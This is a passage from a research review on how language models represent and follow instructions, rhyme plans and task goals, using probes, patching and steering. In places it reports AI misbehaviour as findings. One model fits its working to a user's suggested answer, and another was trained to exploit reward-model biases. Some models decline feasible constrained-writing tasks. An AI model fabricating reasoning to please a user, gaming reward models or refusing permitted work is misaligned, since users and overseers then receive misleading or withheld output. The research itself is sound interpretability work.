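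Blocking words without telling the model makes answers longer instead of shorter, at least in mathematics. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) describes software that blocks a model's preferred choice at the start of each word. The prompt didn't mention the blocking, and solutions to school maths problems became about 1.4 times longer. This suggests that prompted bans shorten answers because the model has processed an instruction, rather than because it has lost access to some words. But the two studies used different tasks, and Llama's answers to maths questions were an exception in the study of prompted bans because they became no less thorough. A fairer comparison would use software to block commas in answers to the same 40 requests.

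### An effect that nobody asked for

In terms of the two-by-two test, the comma ban has an instruction effect on length, even though it doesn't require a shorter answer. An experimenter who measured only whether the instruction changed the plan would count this as support for the instruction account. But a result supports that account only if the target moves towards what the instruction requires.

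Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues give an explanation closer to the habit account. In their view, instruction tuning teaches a model a few templates for thorough answers, and when a ban disrupts them, the model falls back on a minimal reply. The instruction then helps to choose among kinds of answer already set by habit. If the model switches from one template to another, a second ban should do little further damage. Llama fits this prediction, since its ratings fell by 27.0% when commas were banned and by 29.8% when colons were banned too. Qwen also fits. But Mistral's loss grew from 19.0% to 31.2%, which looks more like accumulating damage.

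Alternatively, the model may treat the ban on commas as a sign that the user wants something short and simple. It would then be pursuing a target that it had wrongly inferred from the instruction. Experimenters could rule this out by also asking for an answer as full as the model would otherwise give. A further control would instead tell the model "You may use commas in your response", to check whether any remark about style shortens the answer.

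Patching could show whether the model has already set the length of its answer by the end of the prompt. The experimenter would copy the activations at that point from a run with the comma ban into a run without it. Copying every layer also fixes the first token of the reply, so the experimenter would have to supply the same opening words in both runs. If the patched run then produced a short answer that still contained commas, the model would have set a length before writing, separately from the ban that caused it. If the answer stayed long, the length probably depends on the opening words or on the model's continued attention to the ban.

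## When a model breaks an instruction, what failed?

A model that breaks a ban on commas may have failed to process the ban, or it may have processed it and written a comma anyway. The finished reply looks the same in both cases. Current models still break instructions in work they otherwise do well. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of GPT-6 Astra and other models as agents that use software tools, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the outcome and the final message but broke an added instruction about how to behave.

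### Five kinds of failure

A model may fail to represent an instruction, or it may represent a different one. As described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 made the second error with a Chinese verse form, mistaking the rules of a longer, more popular form for the ones it had to follow.

A model may also represent a requirement that has no influence on the target. When asked a widely shared question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, most leading models answered "walk", although the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, argue that models represent such requirements without using them. This case closely resembles a broken instruction but isn't one, because the requirement is implied rather than stated.

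An instruction may influence the target and still have less effect than a stronger habit. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) asked models for references to journal articles only, and those without written reasoning gave conference papers 57.6% to 64.0% of the time. The paper attributes this to the models reproducing papers they had learned. It didn't examine their internal processing, so we don't know whether they ever had a target that fitted the instruction.

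Sometimes the target is right but the model can't meet it, as when it aims for 50 words and writes 48. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) separates a lack of competence from a failure to follow instructions by checking whether a wrong answer is at least of the requested type. By that measure, a model has followed the instruction if it is asked to translate "dog" into French and gives the French for "cat".

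Finally, a model may decline. GPT-5.2 often does so when told to avoid a letter.

To tell these failures apart, an experimenter needs measurements from before the model starts writing. Suppose a model has to follow a line ending in "night" with one that ends in "stone", and doesn't. The experimenter copies the activation from just before the second line into a neutral prompt, as in the two-by-two test, and reads off the planned ending:

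| What failed | Planned ending | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No representation of the instruction | A rhyme for "night" | Activations after the instruction don't distinguish "stone" from other requested words |
| Instruction represented, target unaffected | A rhyme for "night" | Activations after the instruction do distinguish "stone" |
| Target lost to a habit | "stone" | The model succeeds when the first line doesn't invite a rhyme |
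| Target beyond the model's ability | "stone" | The model fails even then |
| Refusal | None needed | The reply says so |

Only two of these failures bear directly on whether instructions set targets. If the model represents the instruction but still plans a rhyme for "night", that counts against the claim that they do. If it plans "stone" but then writes the rhyme, the instruction did set the target, and the habit of rhyming overrode it later. A misread instruction, a lack of ability or a refusal can occur whether or not instructions normally set the target.

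### The same score for different failures

Vasileva's benchmark shows how much a failure count can hide. Across prompts with one to twelve constraints, models met the lipogram constraint 51% of the time, about as often as when it was the only constraint. Vasileva sorted 5,267 lipogram failures by type. These are some of the results:

| Model | Failures | Declined | Tried and used the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
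| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 443 (90%) | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 397 (92%) | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 50 (86%) | 8 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 28 (19%) | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 3 (0.5%) | 566 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 485 | 0 | 485 |

GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 70B failed almost equally often, but GPT-5.2 usually declined, while Llama never did and the other open-weight models almost never did. The checking program only looks for the letter, and it failed the refusals because their explanations contained it. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro declined about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed. Vasileva attributes the differences between model families to the training that teaches models when to refuse.

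In another 210 failures, the model broke the rule by stating it, as in "Constraint L1 requires no letter 'k'". These account for about a third of Claude 4.7 Opus's failures. A model that writes such a sentence must have represented the instruction.

When models did try, 70.6% of first violations came in the first fifth of the reply, and the median was about 8% of the way through. Vasileva concludes that models use the forbidden letter almost immediately or not at all. But a constant error rate would also make the first violation early. If each word had a one-in-five chance of containing the letter, the median first violation in a 50-word reply would be at the fourth word, which is 8% of the way through. The timing does count against the idea that models follow the ban at first and gradually stop following it.

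Instructions that apply only at the end of a reply may be different. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that compliance with them fell most when the model also had a demanding task. DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with an instruction to end with a set phrase dropped by 50%. The paper attributes this to the instruction losing influence over hundreds of tokens. But the drop could also come from habit, since solutions to maths problems usually end with the answer and a model may stop there.

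### Why success falls as instructions add up

Real prompts often contain many instructions. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, contain about 11.9 constraints on average. Vasileva measured the effect of such loads by varying the number of constraints and rejecting combinations known to be impossible. With *k* constraints in the prompt, the average chance of meeting any one of them was close to

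72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1).

With eight constraints, this comes to about 41%, but the models met all eight in 5.7% of replies. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, first fell below a 50% chance of meeting every constraint when it was given seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% with three or fewer.

Vasileva explains the steep fall by multiplying the probabilities of meeting each constraint, since failures on different constraints are nearly independent. A model that met each of eight constraints 90% of the time would meet all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), even if no two constraints conflicted.

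On average, however, models met all eight constraints more often than they would if each constraint succeeded or failed independently. With a 41% chance each, eight independent constraints would all succeed less than 0.1% of the time. Part of the difference comes from averaging over unequal models. GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of individual constraints at this load, which would give 17% for all eight, while Llama 3.1 405B met 43.0%, which would give 0.1%. Refusals also make constraints fail together, because a model that declines the whole task usually misses several at once.

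Independence also doesn't explain why each constraint becomes harder to meet when others are added. Vasileva suggests that models have a limited capacity to keep track of requirements as they write. Models always wrote the requested number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but did so only 54% of the time on average across all the numbers of constraints tested. The success rate for avoiding a forbidden word, which requires less tracking, fell only from 98% to 90%.

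The benchmark also gives partial credit. On a constraint that forbids repeating any word, replies earned 78.6% of the possible credit, but only 28.4% passed. Vasileva takes such gaps as a sign that models understood the constraint but couldn't maintain it. Ordinary text repeats only some of its words, though, so a model that ignored the instruction would also earn considerable credit. To show that a model tried and fell short, one would have to subtract the credit that replies earn without the instruction.

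Retries provide better evidence about why the models failed. Vasileva let three models answer each prompt five times and counted a success if any answer met every constraint. If attempts had failed independently, retries would have raised success by up to 51 to 54 percentage points. The largest observed gains were 22 to 24 points, even though nearly all the answers differed in wording. The same prompts tended to fail each time, so random slips can't explain many of the failures. The cause may be a lack of ability, a misread instruction or a wrong target.

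### Information that is present but unused

Li and colleagues studied hidden requirements with 100 scenarios like the car wash, each in several versions. In one version the requirement applies but is unstated, in another it no longer applies, and in a third a sentence states it. They trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to tell whether the unstated requirement applied.

The best probes were right 94.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. Yet both models chose the right answer in only about 76% of cases where the requirement applied but was not stated. The strength of the probe's signal also poorly predicted how strongly a model preferred the right answer.

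Li and colleagues then tested whether patching could change the answer. They took the activation at the end of the version that states the requirement and inserted it at the end of the version that only implies it. They measured the effect in *nats*, the units of log probability with natural logarithms. A change of one nat multiplies the ratio between two probabilities by about 2.72.

In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised the gap between the right answer and the tempting wrong one from 1.40 to 7.78 nats, so the right answer went from about 4 times as likely as the wrong one to about 2,400 times as likely. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch changed the gap by −0.07 nats, which is too small to matter. When the requirement no longer applied, the patch changed Qwen's gap by only −0.84 nats, so it did not simply push Qwen towards the same answer everywhere.

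Li and colleagues conclude that models have the information but fail to use it in the decision. Their evidence is incomplete. The versions with and without the requirement differ in wording, so a probe could tell them apart even if the model hadn't worked out what the difference implied. In Qwen, the patched-in activation came from a prompt that stated the requirement, so the patch shows that the model can use the information in that form, but not that it had formed the same representation by itself.

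The failed patch in GPT-OSS-20B is also limited evidence. That model answered correctly 94% of the time when the prompt stated the requirement, so the information must reach its answer somehow. The patch changed one layer at one position, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that patching several layers might have worked. Still, patching succeeded in only one of the two models, although probes succeeded in both.

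A correct answer can also mislead if the model would have given it whether or not the requirement applied. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 88.6% of the time when the requirement applied but only 60.4% when it didn't, because it often gave the cautious answer in both cases. Prompting models to list preconditions first made this bias much worse and barely improved their accuracy when the requirement applied.

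Models can restate instructions they are breaking. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models developed ideas over several turns under a fixed brief. When asked, they restated the brief with 97.3% accuracy, even in conversations where their ideas no longer met it. *Beyond Facts* (2025) describes models that acknowledge their answer may not fully satisfy the question, then give it anyway. But asking a model to restate a brief makes it process the brief again, so accurate recall doesn't show that the brief was active when the model chose its idea.

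A model can represent something without acting on it and still be following its instructions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude models to think about a particular word while writing an unrelated sentence, so the models were supposed to keep the word out of their output. In Opus 4.1, the representation of the word faded to its normal level by the final layer, and the word had almost no effect on the text.

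### Internal signals of compliance

A failure may be predictable before the model writes anything. Heo and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, trained probes on a model's activations before its first output word to predict whether the reply would follow the instruction. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the probes didn't transfer to new types of instruction, so they didn't detect a general signal of compliance.

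The signal depended more on how the prompt was phrased than on how hard the task was. This suggests that some models fail because they represent certain phrasings poorly. But the probe could predict a coming refusal just as well. It can show that a failure starts before the model writes its first word, but not which of the five kinds of failure it is.

Steering can show whether the model was able to comply. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) ran the same requests with and without each instruction, and used the average difference in activations at the end of the request as a steering direction. They then added this direction at one layer while four small open models wrote. When the prompt didn't contain the instruction, steering raised compliance with format rules, such as writing only in lowercase,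 from about 10% to about 30%. When the prompt did contain the instruction, compliance was already between 60% and 90%, and steering raised it further in two of the four models.

If steering fixes a failure, the model had the ability to comply, and the instruction's influence was probably too weak. But Stolfo and colleagues steered at every token, so their results can't show whether the model lacked the right target from the start or lost it while writing.

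The directions also capture some instructions better than others. Steering worked poorly for an instruction to end with a particular sentence. Each prompt specified a different sentence, and averaging lost those differences. In planning experiments, a direction averaged over many requested rhyme words might likewise represent only that the prompt requested some rhyme. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this problem for single words by building a separate direction for each word.

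Another approach is to compare the same model's results with written reasoning on and off. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) did this with Qwen3 models on a standard set of checkable instructions. Overall success changed little, but 10% to 20% of the prompts switched between passing and failing. Reasoning improved compliance with constraints on counting and overall structure, but reduced it for constraints on exact form, such as a ban on commas.

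The reasoning usually addressed the constraint. But for constraints on counting and structure, the relevance of the reasoning to the constraint had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). Senthil Kumar calls this an "execution gap". The relevance scores come from a model trained to rank search results, so they can show that the reasoning discusses a constraint, but not that it handles the constraint correctly.

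Senthil Kumar also patched activations computed while the model processed the prompt, before it wrote anything. Depending on model size, this restored compliance in 32% to 58% of the switched cases for exact form, but only 14% to 40% for counting and structure. Failures of exact form thus seem to depend more on how the model processed the prompt, while failures of counting may arise more often during writing, when the model has to meet the target.

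### When a ban makes the word likelier

An instruction that forbids something has to name it, and naming it can make the model more likely to produce it. Stolfo and colleagues found that adding a direction built from instructions to exclude a word made the word more likely. They suppressed the word by subtracting a direction built from instructions to *include* it.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, examined bans on single words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of 2,500 prompts called for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, with or without an instruction not to use that word. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when its chance of giving the word without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that chance was at least 80%.

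Habit seems to explain part of this, since the strength of the default predicts the outcome. But some failures may be conflicts between two instructions. The prompt also tells the model to answer the question, and "Paris" is the correct answer, so the model may be following that request instead.

Rana then compared the word's probability with and without the ban, counting a prompt as a failure if the model's top answer contained the word:

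| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| Lowered it by more than 10 percentage points | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| Lowered it by 10 points or less | 32.9% | 33.1% |

The middle row most closely matches an instruction that influences the choice but loses to a strong default. In the last row, the ban hardly affected the choice. The ban backfired in about a quarter of the failures, typically with words the model was unlikely to use anyway.

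Rana also found where successes and failures separate. Among words with strong defaults, the two groups looked alike until the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the forbidden word's probability rose to 0.86 in failures but ended at 0.22 in successes. In successes, inserting activations from the run without the ban into the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38, so the ban's effect was present in that layer. These results all come from the token where the model chooses its answer, so they show how it selects a word but not whether it planned that word earlier.

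The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this difference in attention doesn't explain why the ban didn't work.

Rana didn't test a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it, so the increases could come from the mention alone. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) includes that comparison. A forbidden word was much easier to recover from a model's activations than an absent one, but generally harder than one the prompt simply mentioned. Negation seems to weaken the representation the mention creates without removing it.

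Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report a stronger effect in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. In most of the nine open models they tested, the forbidden word was more likely soon after "do not mention X" than after a long stretch of intervening text. But words tend to be more likely soon after they appear, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ban. Mann and colleagues traced the increase mainly to a few attention heads in the middle layers, whereas Rana found the decisive difference in the late layers. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

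Forbidding a word could make a model more likely to plan on using it, even when the output obeys the ban. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "night" and the instruction forbids "light" as the next rhyme. Mentioning "light" could strengthen it as the planned ending, and the model could write towards it, then switch to "bright" at the last moment. An experimenter could detect this by comparing the planned ending at the newline across prompts that forbid "light", merely mention it, or leave it out.

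## What does training to follow instructions change?

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it on requests paired with good answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) and then rewarding the kinds of answers that people or other models prefer. This training could teach the model to plan, direct its existing planning ability at what users ask for, or give it new habits. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version should help distinguish these effects, but the two differ in more than planning.

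### A two-part test on code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues make the most direct comparison in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for features that pass two tests. First, the feature must favour a word the model writes later, which they check by converting the feature's direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Second, suppressing the feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the later word, and remove that word from the output. If suppression works only directly before the word, they call the behaviour improvisation.

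The Gemma-2-2B couplet mentioned earlier, which showed no signs of planning, came from the instruction-tuned version of the model. The model followed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features favouring "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so instruction tuning was not enough to produce detectable planning in this couplet.

The results for code were mixed. The researchers used 60 short Python exercises that the tuned model had solved. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python calls item 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote "1" and failed the exercise.

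The method classified 24 of the 60 exercises, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The model could plan in one exercise and improvise in a similar one, or switch from one token to the next. The base model solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning exercises. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 exercises, all six would have been planning exercises only about 1.3% of the time. But the planning exercises may be harder, and the researchers had chosen only exercises that the tuned model could solve, so the base model could not have solved more of them than the tuned model.

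Some of the base model's failures came from planning towards the wrong target. One exercise asks for the *n*th tetrahedral number, which is n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Both the base and tuned models had features for the "2" in the last factor, but the base model also had features for a minus sign, which led it to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. In another exercise, which asks for the largest number that a set of digits can form, the tuned model planned towards "sort" and the base model towards "max". Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning, rather than creating it, by helping the model select its targets.

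The earliest feature for "2" weakens the tetrahedral example, because it is active on the word "find" in the request, before the prompt has named the kind of number. The model's activation there would be the same for any other kind of number, so it can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature still ruined the answer, which suggests that a ruined answer can result from general disruption rather than the loss of a plan. The features also came from an auxiliary network trained on the base model, so that network could have missed any that arose during tuning. That would favour the conclusion that tuning creates nothing new.

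### Rhyme before and after tuning

Steering avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on a fixed set of features. Maar and colleagues found that tuned models rhymed better than their base versions and scored higher on most measures of planning. Steering towards another noun had a stronger effect on tuned models when the question was neutral, but not consistently when the question suggested a particular answer. The base and tuned versions of a model split words into tokens the same way, so tokenization can't explain the differences. Even the tuned Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters rhymed better than the base Llama and Qwen models, some of which are several times its size.

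The base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B respond to steering at the newline, as the instruction-tuned versions do, so the planning site for rhyme existed in these two models before instruction tuning. But Maar and colleagues suggest that later training "may boost planning".

Higher scores after tuning don't necessarily mean that a model plans more. A base model can fail to rhyme because it stops writing the poem. Gwern Branwen's *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard* includes several models' attempts to continue a rhymed poem by William Empson. An early GPT-3 model sometimes continued with verse and sometimes with invented facts about Empson. ChatGPT's attempts from 2022 all continued the poem.

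Suppose a base model follows the first line of a couplet with a rhyming line in 45% of samples, an unrhymed line in 15%, and something other than verse in 40%. Training that only stopped it from leaving the poem would raise its rhyme rate to 75% (45/60), with no change in how it plans. Tuning could also make a model choose more often a rhyme that it already represented, again without making it plan further ahead.

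Maar and colleagues' planning measures all correlate with how well a model rhymes, so they are open to this objection. The correlations between the measures weakened when the researchers kept only cases in which the model rhymed reliably. A fairer comparison of base and tuned models would use only those cases.

### Blueprints in tuned models

Tuned models repeat passages across their longer answers to the same prompt. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models, including Llama 2, with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common sequence of ten words or word fragments appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers to a prompt, almost twice the base model's share, although the researchers had adjusted sampling to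 make the two models' wording about equally varied overall. When tuned models compared Python with JavaScript, for example, whole passages recurred in the same order, with more varied text between them. The researchers call these passages *anchor spans* and describe them as an implicit blueprint for the answer.

They argue that a model needs such predictability to plan. Each token it writes involves some chance, so it can't be sure of reaching a distant target. Suppose a planned ending requires ten particular tokens in a row. If each has a probability of 0.9, the model will write all ten 35% of the time, but if each has a probability of 0.7, only 3% of the time. In their own text, the tuned models gave their top choice an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models.

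But a model could produce the same passages without a blueprint. If each phrase makes the next one almost certain, a model that improvises will write nearly the same answer a hundred times. Li and colleagues didn't patch or steer the models, so their results can't show whether a representation of a later passage influenced the words before it. They also trained probes to predict tokens up to three positions beyond the next one. The probes worked better on tuned models, partly because those models write more predictable text, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

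The probes also worked across models, and the base model's activations predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's activations predicted the base model's text. This suggests that tuning mostly selects from what the base model could already write. Tuned models were worse than base models at predicting text by other writers, even in datasets of conversations with assistants, so they are confident largely in text written in their own style.

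### Habits that come from tuning

The debate over whether tuning narrows a model's output goes back to 2022, when the pseudonymous writer Janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*. *Mode collapse* means that a model gives a few outputs nearly all the probability. Janus compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with the tuned text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model nearly always replied that there was no one answer. Janus then edited the reply partway through and let the model continue. After most of the edits, the model still ended by leaving the question to the individual, though the prompt hadn't asked for this ending. The result is consistent with a model that represents the ending in advance, but also with one that has a strong tendency to close such answers the same way.

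Janus also asked both models for a random number between 0 and 100. The base model's choices were fairly even, with a slight bias toward 42, while the tuned model had a strong bias toward 97. The tuned model's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to the base model's, so training had apparently created a new bias instead of exaggerating an old one.

Janus first attributed all this to RLHF, then learned that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with it. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports stronger collapse in this model, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning, than in RLHF models. Some RLHF models had more varied outputs than base models.

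Branwen blames mode collapse for the rhymed verse of early chatbots, recalling the realisation that "now GPT could only rhyme". That exaggerates, since a few of the ChatGPT samples on the same page are mostly unrhymed. Branwen dates the recovery from mode collapse to late 2024 and 2025 and credits mainly reasoning models and changes to RLHF, though this is one writer's impression and not a controlled comparison.

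Recent measurements confirm that tuning narrows what models write. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled each story's location, genre and six other attributes. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller base models, but with ordinary prompting, larger tuned models wrote less varied stories than smaller tuned models. In separate training experiments, fine-tuning on more examples reduced variety further.

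Springer and colleagues explain this by splitting the probability of an answer into two factors:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(plan | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, plan),

where the sum runs over all possible plans, meaning the topic, intent or broad structure of the answer. The first factor corresponds to choosing a target and the second to pursuing it. Developers may want to improve only the second, but ordinary fine-tuning also teaches the model the narrow range of plans in its examples.

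To separate the two, the researchers placed a short description of each text's content before the text during the original training. During fine-tuning, the model learned from the answers but not from the descriptions, so its range of plans stayed wide. A model with 2.5 billion parameters trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between ordinary tuned models and base models. So learning to answer requests doesn't have to narrow a model's choice of targets as much as ordinary tuning does. But these models write their plans out as text, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model keeps the two factors separate internally.

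Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured when the narrowing happens. They used Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

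| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons in writing) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, when it was trained on answers from only two other models. Switching off its written reasoning didn't restore the diversity, so planning in writing didn't cause the loss. RL-Zero kept its diversity but followed checkable instructions only 49% of the time, compared with 79% for Think.

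Less varied writing can also be better. The 16 base-model stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with 2.6 for the tuned models' stories. Yet a language model judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time.

Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on checkable instructions. Since all of the latter answers met the instructions, the instructions alone can't explain why the tuned models' answers were so alike; the similarity is a habit that came from tuning. A tuned model's habitual continuation can therefore differ from what was usual in its original training text. An experimenter who estimates habit only from that text may mistake a tuned habit for an effect of the instruction.

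### What a comparison of base and tuned models can show

Running the two-by-two test on both versions of a model would separate the possible effects of tuning. The experimenter would give both versions identical text, count only continuations that remain verse, and patch activations at the same position:

| Effect of tuning | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Creates planning | Patching doesn't move the ending | Patching moves the ending |
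| Directs planning towards instructions | The planned ending depends mostly on the opening line | The planned ending depends more on the instruction |
| Adds a habit | The planned ending is one that usually follows such text | The planned ending is one that neither the instruction nor the base version favours |

More than one of these could be true of the same model. In Gemma 3 27B, the first row is already unlikely for rhyme, because the base version responds to newline steering too. The experimenter could copy the newline activation from the tuned version into the base version. If the base version then wrote a line that led up to the tuned version's target, it must already have been able to pursue that target, and tuning must have changed which target the model chose. This test would work only if the two versions still represent rhymes similarly, which the experimenter could check first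 with ordinary couplets.

Even a clear difference between the versions wouldn't show that learning to follow instructions caused it, because tuning also changes a model's style, what it refuses and how it reasons. An observer can easily credit the wrong training stage, as Janus's mistake about RLHF shows. Repeating the test on each released version of Olmo 3 could show when the change happened, if a model of that size has a position where patching can redirect a rhyme.

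## Do stated task goals set what a model looks ahead to?

Most of the instructions so far have specified the form of a text, such as its rhymes, letters or length. A prompt can also state a goal, such as an answer to work out or a path to find. The goal fixes where the output has to end, and the model has to find steps that lead there. If the task is to get from node 1 to node 2 on a map, the first stop is right only if a path leads from it to node 2. Such tasks are a natural test of looking ahead, but the context can also supply a target without an instruction.

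### An answer suggested by the user

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't compute that cosine directly. The user mentioned that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

The attribution graph shows where 0.8 came from. Features for "4" come from the user's suggestion. Features for "5" come from the question and from the phrase "Multiplying this by 5", which the model had already written. Together, these features lead to features for dividing by 5 and for the result of 4 / 5, which promote "8" as the next digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or the division, the model's response moved away from 0.8.

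The number alone wouldn't have shown this, because the true cosine (in radians) is about 0.755, which also rounds to 0.8. But when the user's suggestion was varied, the model always wrote steps that led to the suggested answer. In a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it always reached the correct answer despite the suggestion, though with some second-guessing.

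The cosine case is backward planning, because the model chose an earlier number so that a later one would fit. It required no forward planning, since the target was already in the prompt and the model could attend to it while writing the cosine. The user had suggested 4 but asked only for the result of the calculation, so the target came from the context rather than an instruction. Lindsey and colleagues can't explain why the model used the suggestion, because their graphs don't trace what makes a model attend to one token rather than another. They conjecture that features for sycophancy or for using hints are involved.

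Training can also supply a goal that the prompt never mentions. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training. When a user asked for a one-line poem, this model added a second rhyme about the poem in about 85% of samples. In the case they examined, suppressing features for the biases cut the probability of the addition from about 48% to 12%. Their graph traces only the first word of the addition, so it shows that a trained goal influenced the decision to continue, but not that the model planned the rhyme.

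In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the options. Before the models had written any reasoning, probes predicted whether they would switch to the hinted option, with an AUC of 65% to 82% (50% is guessing). The models may have already settled on the hinted answer, but the probes could also have detected that a model was unsure of its own answer and therefore easier to sway.

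A second set of probes was trained to predict which option the hint favoured. In one test with Qwen-3-8B, their accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. So the model doesn't seem to keep the hinted answer in one readable form throughout. In Qwen and Gemma, probes could also predict the hinted option at the end when the model had chosen a different one, so an answer can be present in the activations without being the target.

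### Lookahead in path-finding

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, as mentioned earlier, the activations of small models contained information about later tokens further ahead in path-finding than in an artificial grammar. The method compresses all the activations from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes. It does the same with the activation from which the model predicts each later token, then counts how often the codes occur together. The *mutual information* between two codes A and B is

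I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if the codes are independent. If the prompt's code always reveals which of two equally common codes will follow, it is one bit.

In the grammar task, there was only about a fifth as much information about a token ten places further on as about the first token. In path-finding, the shorter paths had four nodes, such as "1 11 8 2", where 1 is the start and 2 is the goal. The prompt activations contained more information about the second stop (8) than about the first (11). The researchers compare this to working backwards from the goal, since 8 connects to the goal directly and 11 only through 8. But the map also leaves less uncertainty about the later stop, which could make it easier to predict.

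Each map had two correct paths and one decoy, with no stops in common. For short paths, the activations contained six to eight times as much information about the correct path the model didn't take as about the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.5 to 1.8. The models may have considered both correct paths or just represented which nodes connect to the goal. The goal was node 2 in every map, so the study can't show whether naming a different goal would change what the models look ahead to.

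The goal does vary in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses the map task described earlier, here with two paths of five nodes. Models trained to predict the next token chose the correct path 50% of the time, however many examples they saw. Models trained to predict two tokens at once reached 100% after 500,000 examples. During testing, both kinds received the same prompts and wrote one token at a time.

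In a simplified version with two layers, the first layer of the successful model attends to the goal named in the prompt, and the second finds the node that leads to it. The path has only one stop between start and goal, so the second token to predict is the goal itself, and training directly rewards the first layer for finding it. The model with ordinary training also had the goal in its prompt, but it shows no such pattern and did not learn to use the goal.

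The benefit varied by task. In a set of logic puzzles, predicting seven tokens at once raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a stated total, it raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Ordinary training is sometimes enough. One model in *Internal Planning in Language Models* solved 92% of the short maps with it. Those maps may have been easier because the goal never changed, so the model didn't have to look up where the path should end.

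### When the model's own text changes the target

In the cosine example, part of the information behind 0.8 came from words the model had written itself. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that a model's own text gradually changes its plan. In their account,

P(plan | text so far) ∝ P(text so far | plan) × P(plan).

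A plan's probability depends on how likely the plan is from training alone and how well the text so far fits it. Yan and colleagues suggest that a human-written prompt differs from the text a model would write, so the model is uncertain and its habitual plan dominates at first. In their account, the uncertainty falls as the model's own output accumulates, and the plan comes to fit the instruction.

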